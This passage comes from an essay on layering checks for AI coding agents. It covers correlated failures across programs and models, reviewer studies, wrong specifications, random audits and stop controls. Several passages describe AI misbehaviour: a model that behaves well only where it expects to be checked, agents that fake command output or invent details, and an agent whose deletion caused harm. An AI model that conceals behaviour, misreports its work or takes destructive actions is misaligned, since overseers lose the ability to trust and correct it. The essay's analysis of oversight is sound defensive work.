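| Checks | All independent | 10% invisible to the first three |
|---|---|---|
| The first three | 30 | 110 |
| Plus one that misses 50%, with the same blind spot if there is one | 15 | 104 |
| Plus one that misses 80%, independently of the others | 24 | 88 |

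If the existing checks share a blind spot, a fourth check that misses 80% of faults but sometimes catches those in the blind spot is more useful than one that misses 50% but has the same blind spot. An accountant who looks at a few invoices might be the first kind of check.

A team that measures its checks one at a time can't tell how many faults get past all of them. If three checks miss 20%, 30% and 50% of faults, the share that gets past all three could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much their misses overlap. To find out, the team has to run the same known faults through every check and count those that none of them catches. That count will still be too low if nobody thinks to include the kinds of fault that all the checks miss.

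### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming is an earlier method that relies on failures being independent. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Once each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted program's.

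Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get them wrong in the same way.

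Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's development process was too casual and that better methods and testing would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, Knight and Leveson respond that their critics' own study hadn't tested for independence. They add that a NASA study of 20 programs had since reached the same conclusion as theirs. This is one side's account of the dispute, but without a test we can't assume that better methods produce independent failures.

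The reply also gives figures for groups of three programs that vote. A single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a group would have failed about once per million inputs. Voting therefore helped a lot, but a safety estimate that assumed independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

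Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. The shop doesn't need software that reliable. With miss rates in the tens of percent, a few hundred planted faults would be enough to reveal a large overlap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, various models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many made the same geometrical mistake of finding the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller.

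Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the original average. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, since a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies can share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*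 (2025) found the same trend. Better models may therefore miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults they miss may be the same.

Some wrong answers tempt almost anyone, so random choice may be too low a baseline for judging whether models make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found more agreement among 38 models than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose text had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance would explain.

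Quiz questions are only a rough guide to code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. This result favours using another company's model for the second review, a comparison that paddo's five weeks of second reviews did not include.

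However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song worked alone, and some records of Claude's reviews can't be verified. The mixed pair also missed 43% of the errors.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code-review samples. Adding a second model mostly added false alarms. All five models found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19.

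If any reviewer can block a change, a fault gets through only when all of them miss it, but false alarms become more frequent. Three independent reviewers that each block 10% of sound changes would together block 27%. A majority vote produces fewer false alarms but can overrule the one reviewer that was right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

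People may be more useful as an additional check than their miss rates suggest, because their errors overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. This result may not carry over to code review, and a person who approves everything without reading it adds no protection.

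### When the written goal is wrong

Automated checks compare a change with a reference such as a test, a written rule or the previous version. If the goal is wrong or leaves out something important, the change can pass every check and still be wrong.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) had four AI reviewers examine five short functions. Each function broke a rule from a particular field, and the reviewers weren't told the rules. One function broke a medical coding rule about which diagnosis can be listed first. Each reviewer examined it five times, and all 20 reviews missed the mistake. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude marked the swapped values as correct every time.

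Tests based on the written rules caught all five bugs. But the tests targeted bugs Zietsman already knew about, so this doesn't measure how well ordinary specifications work. The experiment is small and its bugs are artificial, but it shows that different reviewers can all lack the same piece of knowledge.

Writing the rules down helps a great deal when somebody knows the rule, as the hints given to Mythos 5 did, but it doesn't help when the written rule is wrong. If the accounts department mistakenly asked for half a cent to round down, the agent would build that, the code would pass the tests, and a reviewer would reject the correct version.

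The person responsible for the rule can provide a better safeguard by approving worked examples before the agent starts. One example for the shop is that €10.125 must become €10.13. Someone in accounts might then ask about a refund of €10.125, which "round up" could turn into either €10.12 or €10.13. After the release, accounts can compare a few real invoices with its own calculations, in case the examples were wrong too.

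### Small changes that add up

Suppose each new version of the shop's website is 0.5% slower than the last. The canary release compares each version with the previous one and allows a slowdown of up to 1%, so every version passes. After 200 releases, pages take about 2.7 times as long to load (1.005²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

A simple safeguard for this is to compare each version with a fixed earlier one, such as January's, as well as with the previous one. It is harder to measure whether the code is becoming messy. Five agents might each write a working function for displaying prices, and someone would then have to find all five when the accounts department changes the format.

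The evidence for this problem is indirect. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected some working patches because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. One such patch does little harm, but METR didn't measure the effect of merging hundreds of them.

Monperrus would leave a system's design to design documents and separate architecture reviews. This seems right, but those reviews matter more once people stop reading pull requests. At the shop, an engineer could compare the code with the design document every month, starting with the parts that agents have changed most. The engineer needs the authority to stop new features in those parts until the agents have cleaned them up.

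### When nobody understands the system

People who no longer read the code may still have to repair it. The survey by Newman and colleagues and the Claude Code team's reliance on Claude for explanations suggest that understanding is declining, but neither shows how well people handle emergencies.

Monperrus wants agents to write the explanations, but he acknowledges that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on less explicit knowledge. He recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace those conversations.

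Asking an agent about a system may be enough on an ordinary day, but in an emergency the agent may be unavailable, or its own work may have caused the failure. METR's investigators also found that their analysis agents left out data and invented details, and people need some understanding of a system to notice such mistakes.

A team can measure the loss with a drill. Every few months, the shop could give an engineer a private copy of its system with a planted fault and ask them to diagnose it without an agent's help. If this takes 20 minutes in spring and 90 minutes for a similar fault in autumn, the shop has a problem that its other checks wouldn't reveal. The drill also teaches the engineer something about the system.

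### Behaviour that changes outside the checks

The 3% and 11% figures apply only if nobody chooses where the faults go. They would not apply to a capable model that behaved well where it predicted it would be checked and differently elsewhere. Such a model's good record under observation would be weak evidence about the rest of its work.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but they acknowledge that there is no clean, direct way to measure this. They offer as reassurance that code authors act on the reviewer's comments about as often for both kinds of code, but that comparison misses any problem the reviewer never comments on. The faked command output in the Hugging Face case shows that an agent's account of its own work isn't always reliable.

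Many safeguards work whatever the model's intentions are. An agent that doesn't have a production password can't use it, by mistake or on purpose. These safeguards are the best reason not to treat concealed behaviour as hopeless, and a team should start with narrow access, short-lived credentials, and logs that the agent can't edit. Monitoring the model's written reasoning, which Trębacz and colleagues also recommend, helps only as far as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

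Random audits add some protection because the agent can't predict which changes a person will examine. Suppose the shop audits 5% of changes and its auditors recognise 60% of the bad ones, so each bad change has a 3% chance of being caught. If an agent made 20 bad changes, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. That is far too low to protect the customer list, so access limits have to come first.

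### Ten hours of human attention

Suppose the shop's agents merge 200 changes a week and its engineers have ten hours to supervise them. If the engineers read every change, they have three minutes for each. They would probably approve most changes without comment, like the overloaded reviewers that He and colleagues studied. The shop could divide the time differently.

| Use of time | Hours a week | Gap it mainly narrows | Main weakness |
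|---|---|---|---|
| Approve six goals or plans | 3 | Wrong goals, and accumulated change if the plan covers the whole series | The code may not follow the plan |
| Review eight high-risk changes | 4 | Wrong goals where a mistake would be costly, and some lost understanding | The risk rule may clear a dangerous change |
| Audit four random changes | 2 | Concealed behaviour, and some lost understanding | Most changes go unread, and harm may come before the audit |
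| Maintain and practise a stop control | 1 | Concealed behaviour, by limiting the damage | Somebody has to notice the problem in time |

Plans are probably the best place to start. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, and one plan can cover dozens of changes. If an engineer sees the three steps for replacing the discount calculation together, the last one no longer looks like just a one-word edit. The approved plan should then go to the AI reviewer, which can check the code against it.

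When people review only high-risk changes, they have time to read carefully where mistakes would do the most damage. This depends on the risk rule, however. The shop's rule classed the pricing library as low-risk, so an engineer reviewing only flagged changes would never have seen the update.

The random audit doesn't depend on that rule, but the rounding change would have had only a 2% chance of being one of the four changes selected that week. Over a year, the audits would cover about 200 changes, enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. They also get engineers to read parts of the code they might otherwise never open.

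A stop control takes little time each week, but it is useless if nobody knows when to use it, as with OpenAI's alert on 27 June, or if the harm happens as fast as the deletion at PocketOS. The shop should decide in advance who can stop its agents and which alarms require it, and make sure stopping an agent also cancels its credentials and any jobs it has scheduled. For actions that do permanent damage within seconds, the shop needs an access limit or a required approval that stops the agent before it acts.
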